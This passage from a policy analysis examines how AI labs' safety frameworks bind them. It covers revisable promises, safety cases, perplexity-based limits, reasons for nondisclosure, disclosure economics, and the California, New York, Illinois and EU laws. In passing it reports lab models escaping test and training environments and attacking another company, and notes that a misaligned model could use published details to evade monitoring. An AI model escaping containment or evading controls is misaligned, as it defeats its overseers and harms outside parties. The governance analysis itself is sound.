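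These steps are somewhat at odds with the argument that stopping alone achieves little. Anthropic can answer that it would lose far less ground in six weeks than in an open-ended pause, and that it is using the time to improve security and alignment. The 14-day wait is the more interesting of the two steps because it has a set length, so anyone with access to Anthropic's records could check whether the company had waited that long. The public cannot check, because the wait concerns internal use.

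### Can a promise bind if its author can rewrite it?

Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that a person bound only to himself is not bound, because whoever can bind can also release. Only the person who receives an ordinary promise can release the promiser from it, but a lab that may revise its framework at will can release itself. It will be most tempted to do so when a safeguard is burdensome, which is also when the promise matters.

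Penalties for breaking a framework do not bind a lab to it if changing the framework is cheaper than following it. Suppose keeping a promise would cost a lab $50 million in delays, breaking it would cost $80 million in fines and lost trust, and openly revising it would cost $20 million in bad publicity. The lab will revise the promise, and it would do the same if a breach cost $800 million, because revision would still be the cheapest option. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53 to Nolan in similar terms, saying that companies adopt a plan of their choice and change it "as needed", as long as they do not violate it or lie about it.

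Defenders of voluntary frameworks reply that revising a promise in public harms a company more than this suggests, because journalists, employees and customers can compare the old text with the new, and the company has to explain the difference. Anthropic did have to explain itself in February, but the harm seems to have been modest. It still came first when the Future of Life Institute graded safety frameworks on evidence up to early June.

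The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests that reinterpreting a rule is even easier than revising it. OpenAI explained what it had meant by its rule instead of revising it before the release. Calvin complained that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated it in advance. If companies would rather reinterpret a rule than revise it, revision presumably has some drawback for them. But reinterpretation is worse for outsiders, because they have no new version to compare with the old one.

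A better defence of revision is that rules written early can be wrong. No model had reached Critical when OpenAI wrote that it would halt development at that level. Following the rule literally in August might have forced the company to stop its alignment research and the training that made Astra refuse dangerous requests. Instead, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first, which was probably more sensible than a complete halt. That justifies changing the rule, which OpenAI had more than a year to do before Astra arrived, but it does not justify keeping a strict written rule while following a looser one.

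Anthropic's argument that stopping alone may not reduce total risk is harder to answer. Suppose a careful lab adds 1 unit of risk a year and a careless rival adds 3. If the careful lab stops, and its customers and researchers move to the rival and raise its risk to 4.5, the total rises from 4 to 4.5. If the rival's risk rises only to 3.5, the total falls. Labs have an interest in believing the first case, and it is very hard to measure which case is closer to the truth.

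The answer also depends on the danger. If criminals can already use a rival's equally capable model, withholding another may change little. But when the danger is that a lab's own model will escape from a test and attack another company, as OpenAI's did in July, the lab's precautions matter whatever its rivals do. Competition is therefore a poor reason to weaken promises about containment and internal use.

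At most, the argument supports making some promises conditional, and a conditional promise can still be precise. A lab could promise to pause unless a named competitor has released a model that passes a named test, and outsiders could check both the condition and the pause. But the conditions labs have written depend on their own judgement of who is ahead or how much risk already exists.

A promise that a lab can freely revise still binds it a little, to the extent that changing it is embarrassing. The embarrassment may be enough to stop the lab from abandoning a safeguard that is easy to maintain, but it is unlikely to be enough when keeping the promise would mean falling months behind.

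### Safety cases before training

OpenAI has since proposed two ways of making promises stronger. The first concerns the burden of proof. OpenAI wrote on 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured argument, which the developer can defend, that a system is "acceptably safe" to deploy in a particular setting.

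Under an if-then rule, a lab carries on unless its tests show, or fail to rule out, that a model has reached a threshold. A safety case would instead require the lab to show that continuing is safe before it does so. For a training run like Astra's, the lab might start from the claim that the model cannot attack anything outside the company. It would break this into narrower claims, such as that the training environment has no route to the internet and that monitors would catch an attempt to find one, and give evidence for each. A reviewer could challenge any step. Applying safety cases during training improves on Feakins and colleagues' definition, which concerns deployment, because OpenAI's models did their damage in July, before any release.

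The proposal does not set a standard of proof. Somebody has to decide what is "acceptably safe", and a lab that approved its own safety cases would again be deciding what counts as "sufficiently". OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody planned for. It was working on a framework to codify the practice. In the terms used earlier, this is a statement of intent, but the documentation could become a commitment once OpenAI says what it must contain and who can reject it.

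### Limits shared by every lab

The other proposal is meant to answer the objection about stopping alone. If all the leading labs accepted the same limit, none would fall behind by keeping to it. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for labs to act jointly and governments to intervene to set the pace of development, with concrete proposals to follow "soon".

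Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested a measure for such limits on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing models by how well they predict text. A model gives a probability to each possible next token, and if the tokens that actually follow had probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its cross-entropy loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

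Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing between four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. More capable models generally have lower perplexity.

OpenAI published scores for its own models for the first time. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest. Perplexity cannot be lower than 1, so these figures must be losses or another logarithmic measure. Pachocki treats perplexity and loss as equivalent because each can be calculated from the other.

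Labs would promise not to go beyond a given score until their ability to understand and monitor AI "achieves a certain concrete milestone". Stanciuc points out that Pachocki does not say what the first limit should be or when it should begin. Labs would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims, so the proposal does include some verification.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would be good but other ways of slowing AI would be better. They list four difficulties that Pachocki himself raises. Scores are hard to compare across labs, they do not show which dangerous things a model can do, they miss progress made after the initial training on text, and nobody knows how low they can go. They add that a lab could cheat, for example by training a model never to use the letter Z.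 The model would predict ordinary text badly, because it would give every Z a very low probability, but it could still be extremely capable. Even so, they consider a numerical limit harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case.

Progress after the initial training is probably the most serious of these problems. The runs that OpenAI paused in August used reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed them to continue.

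On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made the idea a kind of company policy. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and labs would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post does not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

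In a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair to the post as it stands but too harsh on the principle, because a limit that moves only when a lab proves its safeguards work could be very strict if somebody else judged the proof. Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of it, and they call this a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make. Judged by what would break it, it is a preference, because no result would oblige OpenAI to stop and the company would still decide whether people had lost control.

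OpenAI has some standing to ask for shared limits. In September it again paused training and testing of its most capable models, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and said this came "at a real competitive cost". Competitors will want to know that others are accepting the same disadvantage. They can measure a released product themselves, but only the lab training an unreleased model can calculate its perplexity, so each lab would have to rely on figures its rivals had calculated in private.

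## The reasons labs give for not publishing

OpenAI wants labs to agree on limits based on perplexity, but until November 2026 it had not published perplexity scores for its own models. Labs have several reasons for keeping information about their models private, some of them good. Each reason justifies withholding only part of what a lab knows, such as the questions in a weapons test, and not a whole safety framework.

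### Publication helps attackers

An attacker who knows how a classifier recognises dangerous questions can rephrase them, and one who knows which conversations nobody screens can ask them there. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that a misaligned model could use the same information to evade the controls on it. Some test content is also sensitive. A list of the hardest steps in making a pathogen, with the correct answers, is close to a set of instructions. Publishing it would also spoil the test, because later models could learn the answers in training.

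The risk of helping someone cause harm is a strong reason to withhold test questions, the workings of safeguards and any weakness the lab has not yet fixed, but it hardly justifies withholding the name of a danger, the threshold or the outline of the response. For example, reading that Anthropic worries about people with an undergraduate science degree does not help anyone make biological weapons.

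The case for publishing findings is less clear-cut, because news that a model can break into hardened systems might encourage criminals to try it or spies to steal it. But this risk has not kept the leading labs silent. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra almost four weeks before releasing it, and Anthropic publicised Mythos Preview's hacking ability while keeping the model from general release.

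Too much secrecy can also weaken security. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found ways around unreleased versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, which helped the companies strengthen them. These testers needed details that the public should not have, and the companies shared them confidentially. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) likewise supported sharing general insights widely and reserving detailed attack scenarios for trusted technical bodies.

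### Publication reveals plans to rivals

xAI has made the trade-secret argument in court, though about training data and not safety. In December 2025 it sued to block a Californian law that makes AI companies disclose what they train their models on. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

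A safety framework can leave out training data, so the argument that publishing helps competitors applies better to disclosures about how labs use their models internally. Charnock and colleagues note that figures on how a lab allocates its computing power could expose its research strategy, and that details of an internal model could alert competitors to a training run well before release. Rivals who learned that a lab had moved much of its computing power to automated research might feel compelled to do the same. This last concern deserves the most weight because the public would also be harmed if disclosure made labs race faster.

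Again, the sensitive information is mostly the finding, not the threshold. If Anthropic found that a model had doubled the speed of AI progress, competitors would want to know. They gain little from knowing that Anthropic would treat a doubling as a threshold, and Anthropic has already published that.

Labs can also delay or simplify what they publish. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs tell auditors and regulators how an internal model is related to released ones, then tell the public after a short delay. Labs could report computing power as proportions or summaries, and publish benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Some labs already reveal more than this when it suits them. Anthropic has said that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, and OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding tool, Codex,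 to debug the training of new versions of Codex. Companies that publish such facts about their products cannot easily argue that similar facts are too sensitive to publish when they concern safety.

Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries cannot remove the risk that regulators will dislike what a lab is doing. But a lab that withholds information for this reason is protecting its reputation rather than a trade secret, which gives outsiders more reason to want the information.

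### The science is too immature for fixed thresholds

Anthropic can make this argument from experience. Its 2023 policy defined safeguards in detail for models it expected soon, but left those for models several generations away largely undefined. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said it had found its capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". A threshold based on a poor test can lead a lab to block useful biology research for no good reason, or to believe that a dangerous model is safe.

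Labs can also find that they are unable to keep early promises about safeguards. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, security strong enough to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions was "currently not possible". A lab that had promised this level of security for its next model would have had to stop, break its promise or redefine it. Anthropic considered defining its higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

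Immature science is a good reason not to set a numerical threshold for a capability nobody can measure, or not to specify safeguards for models that are years away. A lab can still publish the list of capabilities it watches for and a provisional threshold, with a date for reviewing it. It can also say how uncertain it is, as Anthropic did. Even imperfect thresholds can be useful, since Anthropic says its rule on chemical and biological weapons helped push it to develop more accurate classifiers.

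There is also a good argument that immature science makes publication more important. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, notes that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour and says that SB 53's rules on frameworks and reporting should therefore produce the information policymakers need to write better laws. Researchers also need to compare labs' methods to improve them, which they can't do if every lab keeps its methods private.

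### A written promise invites lawsuits

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack shows why a lab's lawyers might recommend silence. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint also accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies.

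Four nonprofits went further in November and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Unlike the other lawsuit, which quotes a lab's reassurances, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings against them, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The nonprofits agree with these warnings and argue that the companies are endangering the public anyway.

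These are allegations, but a lawsuit can be costly for a lab even if it wins. Participants in the *Open Problems* workshop worried that, without some legal protection, companies would have strong reasons to suppress information about risks. SB 53 offers some protection because its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk has an exception, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, for statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances".

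Silence would not protect a lab from every claim. Bonta is suing under nuisance law as well as unfair-competition law. If OpenAI had said nothing about its testing, Bonta would have found it harder to argue that the company misled people, but the attack on Hugging Face would still have happened. Silence can also create legal risk, because companies that sell shares to the public must disclose serious risks to investors. In November, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

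The fear of lawsuits is most reasonable for sweeping assurances, such as a claim that staff watch every test. A lab runs much less risk by publishing the list of dangerous capabilities it watches for, its thresholds and an accurate account of what its monitoring does and doesn't cover. The public benefits if fear of a lawsuit leads a lab to check an assurance before publishing it.

### Safeguards cost money that silent rivals save

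After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that better security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A rival that has promised nothing can skip such safeguards, and no one can show that it broke its word. It may then release its next model sooner and take the careful lab's customers.

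This is a reason to avoid promising an expensive response, but it hardly applies to the watch list or the threshold, which take little effort to publish once a lab has worked them out. Safeguards are not always expensive either. Anthropic managed its protections against chemical and biological weapons "at reasonable costs", although it warns that this may not hold for more capable models.

The cost argument also supports making every lab follow the same rules. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law by requiring companies to monitor models during development and by strengthening cybersecurity requirements. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such protections might be necessary but could create a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI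 had made a similar point a year earlier, writing that large firms could absorb compliance costs but that "early-stage teams often cannot". SB 53 requires a framework only from companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so California could add to that requirement without burdening small start-ups.

### Why silence should in theory be rare

Economic theory suggests that most labs should publish even if doing so has costs. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, firms with private information about their quality will reveal it. Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture notes, traces the result to Grossman's paper on warranties and product quality and Milgrom's "Good news and bad news".

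CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes a process economists call unravelling. The best firm publishes so that customers don't mistake it for an average one. Customers then infer that every silent firm is worse than the best, so the second-best firm publishes too, and so on.

Suppose the quality of labs' safety practices is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers value each lab at the quality they believe it has. If every lab is silent, customers assume the average, 50. If publishing is free, every lab above 50 gains by publishing. The average of the labs that are still silent is then 25, so those above 25 publish as well. This continues until only the worst lab has nothing to gain by publishing.

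Now suppose that publishing costs a lab 15. A lab of quality *q* is worth *q* − 15 if it publishes. If all the labs below some cutoff *t* stay silent, customers value each of them at *t*/2, the average of the silent group. A lab exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between the two, so

*t* − 15 = *t*/2,

which gives *t* = 30. Labs below 30 stay silent and customers value them at 15.

| Lab's quality | Value if it publishes | Value if it stays silent | Choice |
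|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 15 | Silence |
| 30 | 15 | 15 | Indifferent |
| 40 | 25 | 15 | Publish |
| 90 | 75 | 15 | Publish |

For any cost *c*, the cutoff is 2*c*, so publishing would have to cost 50, half the range of quality, before every lab preferred silence. The risks of helping attackers or rivals and of inviting lawsuits add to *c*, but a lab can reduce them by leaving out sensitive details.

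### Where the theory fails for AI labs

Labs have been much less open than this theory predicts. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index of 14 major developers, in which transparency scores averaged 47% on risks and 31% on the measures to reduce them. Several of the theory's assumptions do not hold for AI.

Customers have to be able to verify what a firm publishes. A car maker can back its claims with a warranty, which becomes expensive if the car is bad. But a careless AI lab can copy a careful lab's framework almost word for word, and outsiders may be unable to tell the difference. If a bad lab can make the same claim as a good one at the same cost, sensible customers will ignore the claim, and good labs will have no reason to pay for making it.

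Publishing also benefits a lab only if customers care about safety. Most people choose a model because it is useful or cheap, and much of the harm from a dangerous one would fall on people who never bought it. Suppose customers give safety only half the weight assumed above, so that a lab they believe to have quality *q* gains *q*/2. The lab at the cutoff is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when *t*/2 − 15 = *t*/4, which gives *t* = 60, so most labs stay silent. If customers give safety only 30% of the original weight, the cutoff reaches 100 and no lab gains by publishing.

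The Duke notes list another condition, that the firm always has the information and that everyone knows it does. A silent lab may have bad results, or it may never have run the tests, and customers cannot tell which. Suppose publishing is free, but half of the labs have never tested their models and cannot prove it. These labs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 like the others, so their average quality is 50. They raise the average of the silent group, and labs with bad results can hide among them. The cutoff is then the quality that equals the average of everyone who is silent:

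*t* = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × *t*/100 × *t*/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × *t*/100).

This gives *t* of about 41, so a large minority of the labs that have tested their models stay silent even though publishing is no burden to them. If a law made every lab test, silent labs could no longer be mistaken for labs that had not tested.

Labs may also be unsure what their audience wants to hear, which CLS Blue Sky Blog gives as another reason unravelling can fail. A finding that a model is excellent at hacking might attract security companies but alarm regulators, so a lab may not know whether publishing it would help or hurt it.

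If customers and regulators won't reward openness enough, legislators can require labs to publish. But such a law also changes how labs write.

### The more a lab promises, the more it can breach

SB 53 lets each large developer write its own framework and penalises it for breaking that framework. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, writes in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law holds developers "legally accountable to their own commitments", but that transparency alone is not enough. The approach is attractive because legislators do not have to decide what a safe threshold is, but it also lets a lab reduce its legal risk by promising less.

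If a lab makes ten precise promises and has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year, perhaps through a staff mistake, it has about a 40% chance of breaking at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), assuming the breaches are independent. If the law sets a fine of $1 million per breach, the lab should expect to pay $500,000 a year. A competitor that makes two such promises has about a 10% chance of a breach and should expect to pay $100,000. A third lab that writes that it "may" take "appropriate" steps should expect to pay nothing. The first lab faces the largest expected fines, although it may well be the safest of the three.

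In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a breach only because OpenAI's framework contained a requirement specific enough to argue about. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". If the framework had instead said that OpenAI would consider safeguards against misalignment where appropriate, the Midas Project would have had little basis for an accusation.

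Labs made vague commitments before SB 53, so the law cannot be the original cause. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind half marks for its commitment to share information with governments and other companies. The framework said Google "may" engage outside bodies and would "aim to" tell the authorities about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk. Such wording lowers a lab's grade, but a company lawyer could reasonably prefer it now that breaking a promise carries a fine.

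There are some signs that labs are keeping their ambitions apart from their legal duties. OpenAI and Anthropic have written separate documents to comply with the new laws. Anthropic describes its roadmap of safety goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and says it gives the public far more detail than the law requires. A separate document lets a lab keep its legally enforceable text short and cautious, while facing no penalty for missing its more demanding goals. It may also be the easiest way to meet a law's particular requirements.

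### How to make precise promises less risky

A law could set minimum content, so that no lab could gain by promising almost nothing. It might require each framework to name certain dangers, give at least one measurable trigger for each, and state what the lab will do when a model reaches it. Bommasani and colleagues offer building codes as an encouraging example, since California specifies the height and depth of household stairs to the half-inch and builders still put up houses every day. But they add that it took a lot of trial and error for the code to reach this balance. An early rule for AI could write a bad test into law, and labs might then train their models to pass it or do no more than the minimum.

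Another option is to penalise vague promises. In the example above, each precise promise costs a lab $50,000 a year in expected fines, so precision would be cheaper if each vague promise carried a penalty of more than $50,000 a year. The penalty would have to be much larger if keeping the promise required an expensive safeguard. Labs might also respond with precise but meaningless numbers, so somebody would have to judge whether each threshold was sensible as well as clear.

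Legislators could instead reduce the penalty for breaches that a lab reports itself. The *Open Problems* workshop discussed safe harbours, which protect companies from some liability when they disclose a risk. This protection weakens deterrence, because a lab could break a promise deliberately, report the breach and carry on. Limiting the protection to prompt reports of accidental breaches would help, but investigators would then have to establish whether the lab had intended the breach.

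The most demanding option is for a regulator to approve each framework before it takes effect. The regulator could reject empty wording and thresholds that no model would ever reach. There are few enough large labs for this to be practical. But the regulator would need staff who understood the tests, and it might be reluctant to criticise a framework it had approved. A lab sued after an accident would cite the approval in its defence. Waiting for approval could also delay urgent changes. American pesticide regulation, which Bommasani and colleagues discuss as a success, deals with similar problems through conditional registrations, emergency exemptions and later re-evaluation. An AI regulator could let labs tighten their safeguards immediately and require approval only when they wanted to loosen them.

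## Laws that require labs to publish

The laws that require safety frameworks mostly make mandatory what the leading labs were already doing voluntarily, and labs that don't comply can be fined. None of these laws makes a lab wait for a regulator to approve its framework.

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 showed the limits of voluntary promises. Google released the model, then its most capable, to the public on 25 March without a report on its safety tests, although it had promised in Seoul to be transparent about how it implemented its safety framework. Google said this was because the release was experimental. About three weeks later it published a short report, which experts criticised for giving few safety results and not mentioning the company's Frontier Safety Framework. A fuller version followed at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open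 letter accusing Google of breaking its promise, which the company denied. The Seoul commitments offered no clear way to settle the dispute, because they set no deadline for reporting on a model and gave nobody the power to decide whether an experimental release counted.

California set a deadline a month later. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state Legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

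### SB 53, step by step

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a lab cannot stay under the limit by splitting its training into stages. Most duties apply only to large developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

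The law is about catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It counts only if the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight
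- evades the control of its developer or user

This definition seems to exclude a model that makes human hackers far more productive while they stay in charge of the attack. It also seems to exclude a year of AI-assisted fraud that costs billions of dollars in total but never $1 billion in a single incident.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics. The most important are how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests whether a model has reached them, what safeguards it applies based on the results, and how it reviews the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight.

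The developer then has to "implement" and "comply with" what it wrote. These few words are the biggest change from the voluntary system.

Labs must review their frameworks at least once a year, and they have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and justify it. That appears to let a lab loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version and tell the public up to a month later.

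A developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every covered developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. This rule would probably have applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the law does not count it as a release when a company gives outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and a company could try to describe an "experimental" release that way.

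Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The Seoul commitments let companies withhold similar information but did not require them to indicate where they had done so.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are confidential, as are the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers send to the same office.

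A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, misleading the public about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident and breaking its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue under this law, so a watchdog group that finds a breach can complain about it but cannot take the company to court. Even the smallest company that counts as large earns about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue.

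### What the law leaves to the lab

SB 53 does not specify where any threshold should lie. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators shortly before the bill passed, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks. The table shows how this applies to the six things a forum needs.

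| Element | What SB 53 requires of a large developer | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Watch list | A framework on catastrophic risk, as the law defines it | Which capabilities to test for |
| Threshold | A description of how it defines and assesses thresholds | Where they lie and whether anyone could measure them |
| Stated response | A description of how it applies safeguards | Which safeguards, and whether any result would stop a release |
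| Reported finding | Summaries of assessments and results at release | How much detail to give |
| Verification | A description of how it approaches the use of outside assessors | Whether to use any |
| Consequence | Liability for fines | How much it promises, and so how much it can breach |

A lab could write that a model reaches its threshold when the chief executive, after consulting experts, judges that the model could pose a catastrophic risk. This would describe how the lab defines and assesses a threshold, which is probably all the law requires. Proving a breach would then require showing what the chief executive thought.

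The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law makes reporting mandatory but does little to standardise it. OpenAI and Google can keep using different kinds of threshold, so readers will still struggle to compare them.

The committee's analysis lists provisions that legislators removed from earlier drafts to reduce opposition, including independent audits from 2030, a maximum fine of $10 million and public disclosure of risk assessments for models used internally. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million and dropped a proposal to let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Anthropic supported the bill, but two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

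*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues reasonably that laws should start by mandating transparency, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. But even a light law that leaves the thresholds to labs can require each one to be specific enough for someone else to apply. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices California faces in implementing SB 53. The law does not expressly empower any agency to prescribe that detail, so the state may have to settle it through lawsuits or new legislation.

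### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have copied much of California's approach. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three state laws as sharing one template. Dunne thinks the states coordinated them (*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026). All three laws require large developers to publish a framework, but none requires a state agency to approve it.

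The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have applied the reasonable-care standard discussed earlier and judged the release itself, whatever the lab had promised. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended version replaced the ban with duties much like California's. It also set up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

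Illinois added an annual audit by an independent third party, the first such requirement in any state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, according to a policy brief by Carahsoft, a technology supplier. The audit covers whether the developer complied with its framework, so a lab with a vague framework could pass easily.

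The European Union relies more on its regulator. Its AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter gives its full framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. The company publishes summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risk, and may leave out sensitive details. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) draws the same contrast, with California requiring disclosure to the public and the EU requiring disclosure to regulators.

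| Law | Applies from | What the public sees | What only the authority sees | Who judges adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Framework and release reports, with redactions | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Nobody; the Attorney General can act on breaches |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Framework and release reports | Incident reports, due within 72 hours | Nobody has to approve a framework, but a state office oversees developers |
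| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Framework, release reports and a redacted audit report | Incident reports, due within 72 hours, and summaries of risk from internal use | An auditor judges compliance, but nobody has to judge the framework itself |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Summaries, where needed | Full frameworks and model reports | The AI Office |

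SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in December 2026. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives the reporting deadlines for Illinois. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the law's starting dates and fines, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. European fines are the only ones here that rise with a company's revenue, reaching up to 3% of its worldwide total.

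In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it presents as its complete framework under Californian law but as the "publicly available summary" of its framework under the European Code. European officials can therefore hold OpenAI to a fuller text than Californians can read. However, anyone can compare the published version with what OpenAI does, as somebody did in September.

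### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, the watchdog that had challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex in February, accused the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The new accusations concern the Frontier Governance Framework, which sorts models into risk tiers. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that none of OpenAI's three major releases since May (a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September) came with a tier. The Midas Project also says OpenAI published no assessment of loss of control.

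OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 and that it publishes its findings in system cards. It called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation of our approach" and said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

Nolan and Forlini say the framework commits OpenAI to giving each new model a tier from one to three in each of four categories. OpenAI's wording is looser. The company says it uses risk tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable" and will publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but it does not expressly promise to publish the tier. It also commits to more in some categories than in others.

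| Category | What the framework contains | What the three releases had |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Three tiers, which OpenAI uses for decisions | Assessments under the Preparedness Framework, but no tier |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three tiers, mainly about biological and chemical threats | Assessments under the Preparedness Framework, but no tier |
| Harmful manipulation | A heading and an "exploratory" approach, but no actual tiers | No tier |
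| Loss of control | Three tiers, "exploratory" except for AI self-improvement | No tier and, according to the Midas Project, no assessment |

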